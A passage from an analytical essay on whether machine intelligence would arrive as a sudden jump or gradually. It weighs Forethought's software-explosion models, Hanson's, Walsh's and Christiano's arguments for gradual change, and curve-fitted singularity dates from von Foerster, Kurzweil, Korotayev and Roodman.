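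Another weakness of Good's timetable is its assumption that what evolution did quickly would be easy for engineers. Engineers have not solved problems in the order evolution did. Good mentions in the same essay that computers could already play draughts, which no lizard can do, but nobody had yet built a machine with a lizard's abilities. If machines acquire human abilities in a different order, the short time evolution took over the last stage is weak evidence that engineers will complete it quickly.

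### Three routes to a jump

Feedback is the usual explanation for a jump, but finding a missing insight or copying a finished system could also produce one, whatever the value of p.

Machine intelligence might jump abruptly if hardware becomes powerful enough before anyone finds the right software. Vinge expected many false starts in writing the software for a thinking machine, so he thought hardware would be substantially more powerful than the brain by the time somebody got it right. He imagined the researchers' surprise, since all their previous models had been unresponsive and they had only been tweaking some parameters. Bostrom argued similarly in *Superintelligence* that if one missing insight delays human-level AI for a long time, finding it may take the machine from below the human level to far above it without stopping in between. The size of the jump would depend on how much spare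 hardware had built up in the meantime.

AI Impacts' objection to sudden gains from hardware applies here too, so this route requires earlier systems to be nearly useless. That was a reasonable assumption in 1993, but it doesn't describe current AI well. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes AI companies that were already using their systems to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data. A new insight could still make such systems much better, but they already work, which leaves less room for an abrupt jump.

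Copying is the simplest of the three. Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when the training ends, its developer can use the same computers to run a great many copies. In March 2025 Forethought, a research organisation, estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, with each copy producing about ten words a second, and expected many millions within a few years. If the system could do the work of a top AI researcher, the supply of such researchers might rise from thousands to millions soon after one training run, without any further discoveries. Copying matters especially to people who judge superintelligence by its total output, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) do when they describe an intelligence explosion as leading to systems that far surpass biological humanity as a whole.

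However, the first such system might be too inefficient for this. Forethought points out that it may have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the jump would not happen until someone made the system more efficient.

Making more copies of a machine, or running them faster, gives a jump in the quantity of thought but not in its quality. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of living as a dog. To get a jump in quality, the copies have to build something more intelligent than themselves, so the argument depends on the feedback again.

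### Models of a software explosion

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe feedback in AI software as the classic scenario. Forethought examined this scenario in a 2025 analysis by assuming that AI can do every task in AI research and development and that the amount of hardware is fixed. If progress still accelerates, software must be the cause, and the explosion doesn't have to wait for new chips.

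In a toy model, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each doubling of software efficiency is than the last. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the number of papers goes 2, 6, 18 while the number of researchers goes 1, 2, 4, so the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The threshold is a factor of exactly two, at which every doubling takes 2 months.

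Outside the toy model, Forethought describes the feedback with a number *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If research effort accumulates at a rate proportional to the level of the software, p equals 2 − 1/*r*, so *r* = 1 corresponds to p = 1.

One can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought reports estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI for five areas. The last two columns of the table are calculated from *r*.

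| Area | Central estimate of *r* | Equivalent p | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 | 119% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 | 82% |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.38 | 77% |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.71 | 61% |

Four of the five estimates are above the threshold, but the uncertainty is large. For image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of the five, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raises the estimate to between 1 and 4 because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training. It then lowers the estimate to between about 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and some of them may have depended on that growth.

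Forethought's illustrations start with software that first doubles in a month. From that starting point, if *r* is 0.5, p is 0 and the software improves along a straight line, becoming about 12 or 13 times better in a year. If *r* is 2, p is 1.5 and the formula reaches infinity after about 102 days. Forethought's best-guess range therefore covers both steady progress and an explosion. In the terms of Bostrom's book, even the explosion would be only a "moderate" takeoff, because a "fast" one lasts minutes, hours or days.

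Hardware might also hold up the explosion more directly, because AI researchers need computing power for their experiments and a training run can take months. Forethought answers that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Developers could also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of the time and still leave a tenfold gain for making the system larger. These workarounds are plausible, but nobody has tested them in a software explosion. Forethought concludes that such an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and people don't prevent it, and that we can't be confident either way.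 It adds that hardware probably would not stay constant, which makes an explosion of some kind more likely.

The analysis doesn't assume any break in the curve, so the explosion is a "jump" only on the timescale of people and institutions. The effects outside AI need a further argument. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, but that would require laboratories and factories to keep up with the software.

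The size of the jump is even harder to estimate than its speed. *r* has to fall to zero at the physical limits, but Forethought sees no good reason to expect those limits to be only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can automate AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates the limits from interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and reviewers then checked the results. In reply to a critic, one of its authors called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that the range in the simulations should have been much wider, with more probability on really dramatic explosions.

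## The case for gradual change

People who expect gradual change can still believe that machines will surpass us. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, which would be between 2046 and 2056. He doubted only that its intelligence would then grow at a runaway pace. In 1998, Max More doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI, and doubted even more that it would change the world in days or weeks.

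### Easy improvements come first

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea, and 13 did. In his own comment he described an assumption behind many runaway scenarios, which is that an engineer redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, this shortens the time it needs for the next 1%, and each 1% is as hard as the last. If the first step takes a month, the engineer's intelligence doubles in about 51 months, doubles again in about 25 more, and becomes infinite after 101 months in total.

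Hanson objected that engineers make the easiest improvements first. If each step needs 2% more work than the one before but still makes the engineer only 1% faster, the work per step grows faster than the engineer's speed. The first doubling of speed then takes about 100 months and the second about 200.

His evidence came from ordinary life. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so extra schooling eventually adds less and less to what people can produce. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose a lot over the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach, but they rose at a steady rate. Computers made engineers "smarter" for decades, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did not speed up, because designing chips got harder too.

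The schools and factories are weak evidence, because no student or factory worker can redesign a brain, which is the kind of improvement Yudkowsky thinks history lacks. Moore's law is a better example, because engineers used computers to design better computers and progress still didn't accelerate.

Hal Finney answered this in an email discussion with colleagues. He thought computers might have been too weak to contribute much, since there was presumably a threshold of power below which they made little difference. If their total power came to exceed humanity's by thousands and then billions of times, and their problem-solving methods were as good as ours, our ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor. Hanson replied that if total computing power is what matters, and it keeps growing at its present rate once it dominates the economy, output might double every two years. Even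 then, he wasn't sure that growth would be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

This version of gradual change would still be extremely fast by any standard other than Vinge's. An economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while one that doubled every two years would grow about a million-fold over a forty-year career.

### One gain or faster growth

Hanson's second point is that faster calculation raises the economy's output once but doesn't make output grow any faster afterwards. If calculations take less time, because the machine is either smarter or has a faster clock, some kinds of production become cheaper and the economy produces more.

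The table starts with an economy of 100 that grows 3% a year. In the third column, output doubles once in year 10 and then grows at 3% again. In the last column, the growth rate doubles in year 10 instead.

| Year | No change | Output doubles once | Growth rate doubles to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 134 | 269 | 134 |
| 20 | 181 | 361 | 241 |
| 30 | 243 | 485 | 431 |
| 50 | 438 | 877 | 1,382 |

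The economy that doubles once stays about 23 years ahead of where it would have been. The economy with faster growth gains nothing on the first day, but it overtakes the other in about year 34 and keeps pulling away. Someone who argues that superintelligence would cause runaway growth therefore has to show that it changes the growth rate and not just the level of output.

However, a single doubling is a jump. If the gain were a thousandfold, that year would stand out even if growth returned to 3% the next. Hanson's point is a good argument against an endless explosion, but it doesn't limit the size of a single gain.

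People who expect an intelligence explosion will say that one gain would lead to others, because faster machines would design still faster ones. Hanson accepted that growth rates may rise with the size of the world economy. But he thought this feedback had been operating for millennia, so it gives no reason to expect growth to accelerate faster than it has in the past.

That is a good reply if machines are like earlier tools, but Hanson noticed that they might not be. If people could upload human minds into computers, the number of "human" workers would no longer depend on how fast people reproduce, and he expected this to cause spurts of economic growth. Raising a worker takes about twenty years, but a copy is ready as soon as there is a computer to run it on. If factories can make computers that do people's work, the labour force can grow as fast as the factories do, which could raise the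 growth rate itself. So Hanson's argument is much stronger against a one-time gain in speed than against a labour force that people can manufacture.

### Walsh's objections

Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. A system might use machine learning to prove mathematical identities without being able to improve the learning algorithm. By 2016, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, but people still had to improve the algorithms, and found it difficult. Walsh added that people, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

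This shows that a machine could be superhuman at mathematics and useless at AI research. But improving a learning algorithm is an intellectual task, so a machine that matched people at every intellectual task could do that too. Walsh's evidence is also weaker now that AI companies use their own systems to develop AI.

Walsh also asked why the human level should be a tipping point. Human intelligence varies, so it isn't clear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived before runaway growth began. Some people answer that humans are special because we are the first creatures able to design new intelligence. Walsh replied that this assumes we are clever enough to design something that starts a runaway, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. He is right about the logic, but he allowed that there could be a tipping point at some other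 level. If that level is above ours, the jump might come later, after people have slowly built machines that reach it.

Walsh's argument from diminishing returns uses a series like the one Chalmers considered. Walsh wrote that if each generation improves by only half the last change, the system will never do more than double its intelligence. This is true only if the first generation adds no more than half of the original intelligence. If the first generation triples the system's intelligence, the same halving gives a limit of five times the original. If the first gain is half of the original intelligence but each later gain is 90% of the one before, the limit is six times the original. Gains that shrink at a fixed rate like this always have a limit, but we would need to know both the first gain and the rate to calculate it.

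Returns could also diminish because the subject gets harder. Walsh took this idea from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who called it the "complexity brake". Allen thought that as we understand natural systems more deeply, we need more and more specialised knowledge to make further progress. The problems an AI had to solve could then get harder faster than the AI improved.

Other limits come from physics and mathematics. If each extra item in a problem doubles the number of steps needed to solve it, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Walsh conceded that much of this theory is about the worst case, and that AI often uses shortcuts that work well in practice. The same mathematics limits any mind, including ours, so it doesn't show how far machines could surpass us. Walsh also conceded that he saw no reason to think we are close to the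 limits of intelligence, though he saw little reason to think those limits are far above us.

Some sceptics go further than Walsh. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Walsh quoted, wrote that there is "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". That much confidence is hard to justify. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen (2011) multiplied three probabilities: that people will build human-level AI within 100 years, that it will then rapidly and repeatedly improve itself, and that this will transform the world beyond recognition. He thought a reasonable person could choose anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for the first two and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the third, which gives a product between 0.2% and about 73%. Nielsen argued that a much lower estimate would require a deep insight into why the singularity won't happen, and he didn't think anyone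 had one.

Nielsen's ranges are only his judgement, but they help show how much Walsh's arguments could lower the estimate. Those arguments mostly concern the second probability, so someone who found them very persuasive might choose 0.1 instead of 0.5. That would make the singularity five times less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

### Curves that level off

The physicist Theodore Modis has long argued that the growth curves behind singularity forecasts are logistic. Kevin Kenny made a similar point about natural processes in a comment on the Princeton CITP post, and added that predicting where such a curve will turn is almost impossible until you are nearly there.

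World population, for example, grew at a rising rate for a long time, but Sandberg reported in 1998 that in most models the population would level off at around 11 billion within a century or so. Once people could expect their children to survive and had pensions to live on, they wanted fewer children, so growth could slow without food or space running out. A growth trend can therefore change because people start behaving differently, and extending the curve would not predict this.

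Chislenko thought people keep making the same mistake with each new growth curve. They plotted population until it slowed, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. Whatever is growing fastest attracts the most attention, often just before it peaks, and all of history starts to look like preparation for it. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

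Vinge agreed with Chislenko about the habit but thought computing was a special case. He argued that the plausible connection between powerful computers and superhuman intelligence gives an objective reason to watch the growth of computing power in particular. This is a fair reply, although it makes the forecast depend on that connection rather than on the growth curve.

A logistic curve can also be very steep. It takes about 13 of its early doubling times to rise from 1% of its ceiling to 99%. That is more than a century if the early doublings take ten years each, but only a little over a year if they take a month each. Modis could therefore be right that growth always levels off, and people could still live through what they would call a jump.

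Vinge described a different way for progress to level off, called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". In this scenario, the best that software can do rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so if hardware power doubles every two years, software improves by a fixed amount every two years. Vinge didn't claim this was true, but suggested watching how programmers build their largest systems. If they kept using deterministic engineering methods, he would expect Murphy's Counterpoint to hold. If they turned to unpredictable, almost biological methods, he thought we were probably heading for the singularity. Developers now train their leading AI systems instead of writing out the rules by hand, so by Vinge's test Murphy's Counterpoint looks less likely than it did in 1998.

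### A superintelligence still has to wait

More's objection would hold even if all of these arguments failed. A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money, and would have to work with people, companies and other machines that are slower than it is. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before there was much sign of higher productivity, because they first had to reorganise their work around the computers.

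Waiting for experiments limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose that thinking takes 90% of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes 10%. A mind that thinks 100 times faster would finish the project only about nine times sooner, and even an infinitely fast one would finish at most ten times sooner. A faster mind might also choose its experiments better. If it needed only half as many, it would finish about 17 times sooner, so better choices can raise the limit, but faster thinking alone can't remove it.

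More also thought that one superintelligence, or even a few, wouldn't speed up the whole economy very much. He granted that millions of very fast minds working together would bring impressively rapid improvements, but he still didn't expect a radical break. If developers can copy a newly trained system as easily as Forethought expects, the case of a single superintelligence is less useful.

Vinge replied that these delays come from our infrastructure, and that superhumans would soon have their own. He also expected new technologies to be so much better and so easy to install that people would adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. But he hoped he was wrong about the speed, because he thought a slow transition would be much safer.

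*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the best-known recent version of the case for delay. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which it still counts as normal technologies. The full text, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects "fast takeoff" scenarios. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates several stages. A company invents a language model, somebody turns it into a code editor, individuals start using the editor to make simple apps, and eventually people might expect software made just for them. There is a limit to how fast each stage can happen, so he expects the effects to unfold over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the Knight Institute, lists some of the things that slow AI's economic impact: companies have to build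 products, change how their employees work, and deal with regulation.

The argument has influenced people who don't accept all of it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. Narayanan and Kapoor report that he and many others find their framework useful for thinking about the economy but are unconvinced by their views on safety. *AI is not normal technology* also accepts that AI will spread slowly where safety is critical, but argues that calling AI "normal" obscures how it might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

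*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AGI as a universal solvent that will "dissolve the dross and cruft of human institutions". The paper is right that institutions don't disappear because somebody invents something clever. But institutions mostly delay the people who have to go through them. A hospital needs approval, training and new routines before it can rely on an AI system, whereas an AI company can use its own system for research as soon as it works. Slow diffusion is therefore strong evidence against a sudden change in hospitals, but much weaker evidence against one inside the company.

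### A slow takeoff can take only a few years

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made a different case for gradual change. He expected weaker AI systems to transform the world before anyone built a very powerful one, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will probably make it first. If a slightly worse superintelligence is enormously valuable, the economy will be growing very quickly by the time the better one arrives.

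Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four years have to end before the one year starts, since otherwise any economy that doubled in a year would pass the test. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, more than six times a rate of 3%. He thought the whole process would take only a few years and that people could easily fail to deal with it unless they had prepared.

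A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently Christiano, showed how small the difference is. Suppose AI does the same kinds of work as people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI and people produce about the same amount. The table below compares this case with one where AI output quadruples every year. In both cases, human output grows 3% a year and is 100 when the one-year doubling begins.

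| Years from the start of the one-year doubling | Total if AI output triples yearly | Total if AI output quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 90 | 89 |
| −3 | 95 | 92 |
| −2 | 105 | 97 |
| −1 | 130 | 110 |
| 0 | 200 | 150 |
| 1 | 403 | 303 |

In the tripling case, output more than doubles in the first four years, from 90 to 200, so the takeoff is slow. In the quadrupling case, output rises by only about two thirds before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast. In either case, people would see fairly ordinary growth for a couple of years and then an economy they no longer recognised.

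The main argument against Christiano comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no technology, so a small change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for anything like technological skill, so when it began selecting for such skills, there were easy gains to make. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so they shouldn't leave gains of that size unused. One reader objected that von Neumann's brain was about the same size as anybody else's, yet he was far better at creating technology. Christiano agreed that his answer was a bit weaker for differences between people.

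Another reader suggested that a single new algorithm might suddenly make an intractable part of the problem easy. Christiano didn't know of a case in which this had mattered much to the economy, and said finding even one would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff. This is a good way to argue, because the other side then knows what evidence to look for.

Christiano's argument also conflicts with the argument from slow diffusion, so we can't combine the two into a stronger case for gradual change. His argument depends on businesses adopting the weaker systems quickly enough to double world output before the powerful ones arrive. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, and developers nevertheless build a superintelligence within a few years, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, because the early systems won't have had time to double output.

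*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. A commenter who seems to be Christiano later raised a 30% estimate to between 40% and 50%.

Tom Davidson modelled this kind of takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measuring it by the tasks AI can do rather than by economic growth. He assumed that AGI arrives by 2100 and estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to all of them. He gave about a 10% chance that this takes less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years, and 80% less than ten years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a path to the side of Mount Everest, which has no sudden breaks but is too steep to ski down safely.

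Even these estimates depend on how takeoff is measured. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so research would already be moving quickly by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks. If he instead measures from when AI can do 20% of AI research to when it can do all of it, the chance of a takeoff in under three years falls from about 50% to about 30%.

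## Dates drawn from growth curves

People who disagree about how long a takeoff would last can still use the same method to date it. They choose a quantity that has grown for a long time, fit a curve to its history, and read off the year when the curve goes to infinity or reaches some threshold. Over the past century or so, this method has produced dates from 1921 to 2052.

### The population equation

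The most famous of these dates came from a study of population, not machines. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his students supposed that people are different because they can talk to one another and cooperate. A larger population is then a stronger coalition against nature, so its growth rate rises with its size *N*:

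dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

If *k* is close to 1, this is the hyperbolic rule. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, looked for the constants that fitted them best, and got:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" dates doomsday to 2026.87, with a margin of about five and a half years either way. The date falls in mid-November because that is 0.87 of the way through the year.

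The table compares populations from the formula, in billions of people, with United Nations estimates. The last column gives the yearly growth rate that the formula requires, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Formula | Estimate | Growth rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
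| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | 34% |

For more than thirty years the formula underestimated world population. Stuart Umpleby's list of replies to the paper includes one from 1987 called "Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says population began to fall short of the formula around 1993, and the table also shows the two crossing in the 1990s.

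But the growth rate had started falling long before. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reports that it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), puts the peak in the early 1960s. Population stayed ahead of the formula for another generation only because it had started ahead and had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a slightly higher curve, 215 billion divided by (2027 − t), and population departs from that curve starting in the early 1970s. So a population total can stay close to a curve for decades after the pattern of growth has changed.

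Higher incomes had once gone with faster population growth, but *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018) describes how this feedback reversed when incomes rose far enough above subsistence. Demographers call the reversal the demographic transition. Von Foerster and his students had no term for it in their equation, but they did recommend something similar, writing that keeping the population constant would mean cutting the birth rate to about half. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK, but the population is still growing, partly because people live longer.

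Even without the demographic transition, biology would have stopped the population from following von Foerster's formula. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the "generation time", the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop, shrinks towards zero. In the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before the population becomes infinite. By the middle of 2025 the population would have had to double in nine months, the length of a human pregnancy.

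TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation as an illustration. Korotayev argues that the equation's real implication was that a centuries-old growth pattern was about to end, which it did within a few years. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it leaves little of the forecast, because knowing that the pattern must end before 2026 doesn't tell us when it will end or what will end it.

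The date was also less precise than it looked. The 1960 paper estimated that, using the records of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. These errors measure only agreement with the 1960 calculation. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the formula, suggests setting doomsday to about 2100 and *k* to 1.17, which also gives a "reasonably nice fit". The fit is judged only by eye, but the change moves the date by more than seventy years. Population figures for the distant past are uncertain too. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) uses the economist Angus Maddison's estimate of about 231 million.

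### Kurzweil's steps to 2045

Kurzweil's date comes from a trend that resembles an exponential, so he needed a threshold as well as a curve. In *The Singularity Is Near* he starts by tracing the number of calculations per second that $1,000 can buy, through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. He finds that this number kept doubling, and in less and less time.

Next, Kurzweil estimates that imitating a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expects $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. Ten billion brains would need 10²⁶, which he expects $1,000 to buy by the mid-2040s. If people then spend a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines will perform 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains together. He considers this change profound enough to count as the Singularity, so he dates it to 2045.

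Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 takes about 33 doublings, or one every nine months over 25 years. If each doubling took a year, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2053, and if each took two years, in about 2086. The date also depends on how many times the capacity of all human brains counts as profound, and computer prices give no reason to choose a billion. With nine-month doublings, a threshold of a thousand times would give a date of about 2030, and a million billion times would give 2060.

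Kurzweil's defenders can answer that when growth is exponential, even a large error moves the date by only a few years. If the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he assumed, that would take only ten more doublings, or about seven and a half years. This is a good reason to trust the method for a forecast like "some time this century", provided the doublings continue. The method is less reliable for a particular year, since several errors of that size could add up to decades.

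The more serious objection is that computing power is not intelligence. In a 1998 discussion, Chislenko imagined a computer that could match a small insect. If computers became a million times faster in forty years without better design methods, he wrote, we would just have a lot of very fast insects. Bostrom's intuition was that with enough hardware, methods such as neural networks would succeed fairly quickly, perhaps within a few years. The success of large neural networks since then supports Bostrom's general point. But the forecast still has to account for the step from computing power to abilities, and neither Kurzweil's price data nor Bostrom's intuition establishes how long that step takes.

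### Milestones since the Milky Way

*The Singularity Is Near* also has "Countdown to Singularity" charts, in which Kurzweil plots major events in the history of life and technology against the time until the next one. The data for one chart came from Modis, the physicist who defends logistic curves. His list, as Kurzweil used it, has 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way ten billion years ago to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

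Korotayev, who studies world history with mathematical models, turned the gaps in this list into rates, a step he took from the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. For example, Modis puts the steam engine and the political revolutions in France and America 225 years before 2000, and the next milestone, which combines modern physics, radio, electricity, cars and aeroplanes, 100 years before 2000. The gap is 125 years, so the rate is 0.008 milestones a year. Korotayev found that the best curve through all such points is:

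y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

For 1775 this gives 0.0081, which is very close. It gives about one milestone a century two hundred years before 2029, and about one a millennium two thousand years before. Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential, but Korotayev points out that the curve in Kurzweil's own chart is a hyperbola that reaches its singularity in 2029, not 2045.

Korotayev then did the same with a list that Panov had made independently. It runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Here the best fit was:

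y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

Each curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation in the rates. Korotayev at first had "serious doubts" about the choice and dating of the milestones, and says he took the milestones seriously only after he saw how well the two lists agreed. Modis worked in Geneva from English-language sources, and Panov in Moscow from mostly Russian ones. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Yet the lists give nearly the same equation, with singular years only two years apart. Von Foerster's population formula also has nearly the same shape and date.

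This is the best argument for the milestone method, but two people using different sources can still share a bias. Both men compiled their lists around the turn of the millennium, and people know more about recent events than remote ones. Suppose a historian lists one event from a year ago, one from two years ago, one from four, and so on. Thirty-four events reach back more than eight billion years. The gap after each event is half its age, so the rate is 2 divided by the event's age. This is nearly Korotayev's curve, which has 2.054 in place of 2, except that the singularity always falls in the year the historian makes the list, so a list made in 1700 would put it in 1700.

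Real lists aren't quite that bad. Modis and Panov get singularities almost thirty years after they chose their milestones. But some of their choices look like hindsight. Modis counts the first flowering plants as one milestone, and also counts the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik together as one. The recent rate would have been much higher if he had split up that group, and lower if he had merged it with the previous milestone.

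The excellent fit doesn't make the date reliable either, because most of the milestones are too old to affect it. Changing only the 2029 in Korotayev's first equation to 2100 lowers the rate at the invention of agriculture by less than 1%, at the Renaissance by about 11%, and in 1950 by nearly half. The last few events therefore almost entirely determine the year. In Panov's list, the final gap runs from the information revolution of 1950 to the collapse of Communism in 1991. If we ignore the exponent of 1.01, that gap alone implies a singularity in about 2027. If Panov had ended the gap with an event in 2001 instead, it would imply about 2046.

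Others have used the same general approach and got quite different years. Panov, using a method based on how much each gap shrinks from the last, calculated 2004 from the same list Korotayev used to get 2027. Korotayev also reports that Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from a similar list, and that Henry Adams, who applied the approach to human history in 1909, got 1921 from one version of his calculation and 2025 from another.

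Korotayev's first equation, read literally, gives about three new milestones between 2019 and 2027, and a rate of one a year by 2027. Modern AI might count as one of the three, but it is hard to name two more that belong on a list with agriculture and the steam engine.

Korotayev thinks the singular year marks an inflection point rather than a literal singularity, with acceleration giving way to a long slowdown around that time. His main evidence is population, which followed the same kind of curve only until the early 1970s, decades before the singular year. He supports the comparison with a calculation by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 from one of Panov's milestones to the next, while the time between milestones shrank by a similar factor. If more people produce milestones sooner, slower population growth should eventually make milestones less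 frequent.

The historian Akop Nazaretyan disagrees with Korotayev, who expects a slowdown, and thinks the curve will turn vertical around the middle of the century. Korotayev has the better case, because growth has already slowed on a related curve. But his forecast assumes that people will remain the source of new ideas, which a believer in the technological singularity would deny.

### The growth of the whole economy

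Using economic output avoids the problem of choosing milestones, although the early figures are partly guesswork. Hanson (2000) used it to ask whether a long record of growth could justify the high stock prices of the time. He described history as a series of exponential growth modes. In his fit, world output doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people hunted, every 900 years while they farmed, and about every six years once industry had fully taken over. Each new mode began after the previous one had multiplied output a few hundred times, and it grew more than a hundred times faster. If the pattern holds, another mode could begin within about a century of his paper and double the economy in days.

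Hanson's forecast is closer to a jump than a hyperbola is, because growth would move quickly from one finite rate to a much higher one. But he generalised from only two transitions, hunting to farming and farming to industry, and he treated the result as a weak suggestion. The timing is also imprecise. Multiplying output a few hundred times takes about eight doublings, which would take about 50 years at six years per doubling, or about 150 years at 19 years per doubling, the length of the most recent one.

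David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went back to a single curve but added chance. He measured gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, based on his figures of four million people and $400 each, and ends at about $74 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. In his model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks like the Black Death can disrupt this pattern. He fitted the model to the record and simulated 10,000 alternative histories.

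When the simulated histories start in 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 1527. In a smaller run of twenty histories, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one and still hadn't by 5000 CE in others. When the histories start from the actual output of 2019, the median year is 2047, the 95% range is 2031 to 2063, and the probability that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

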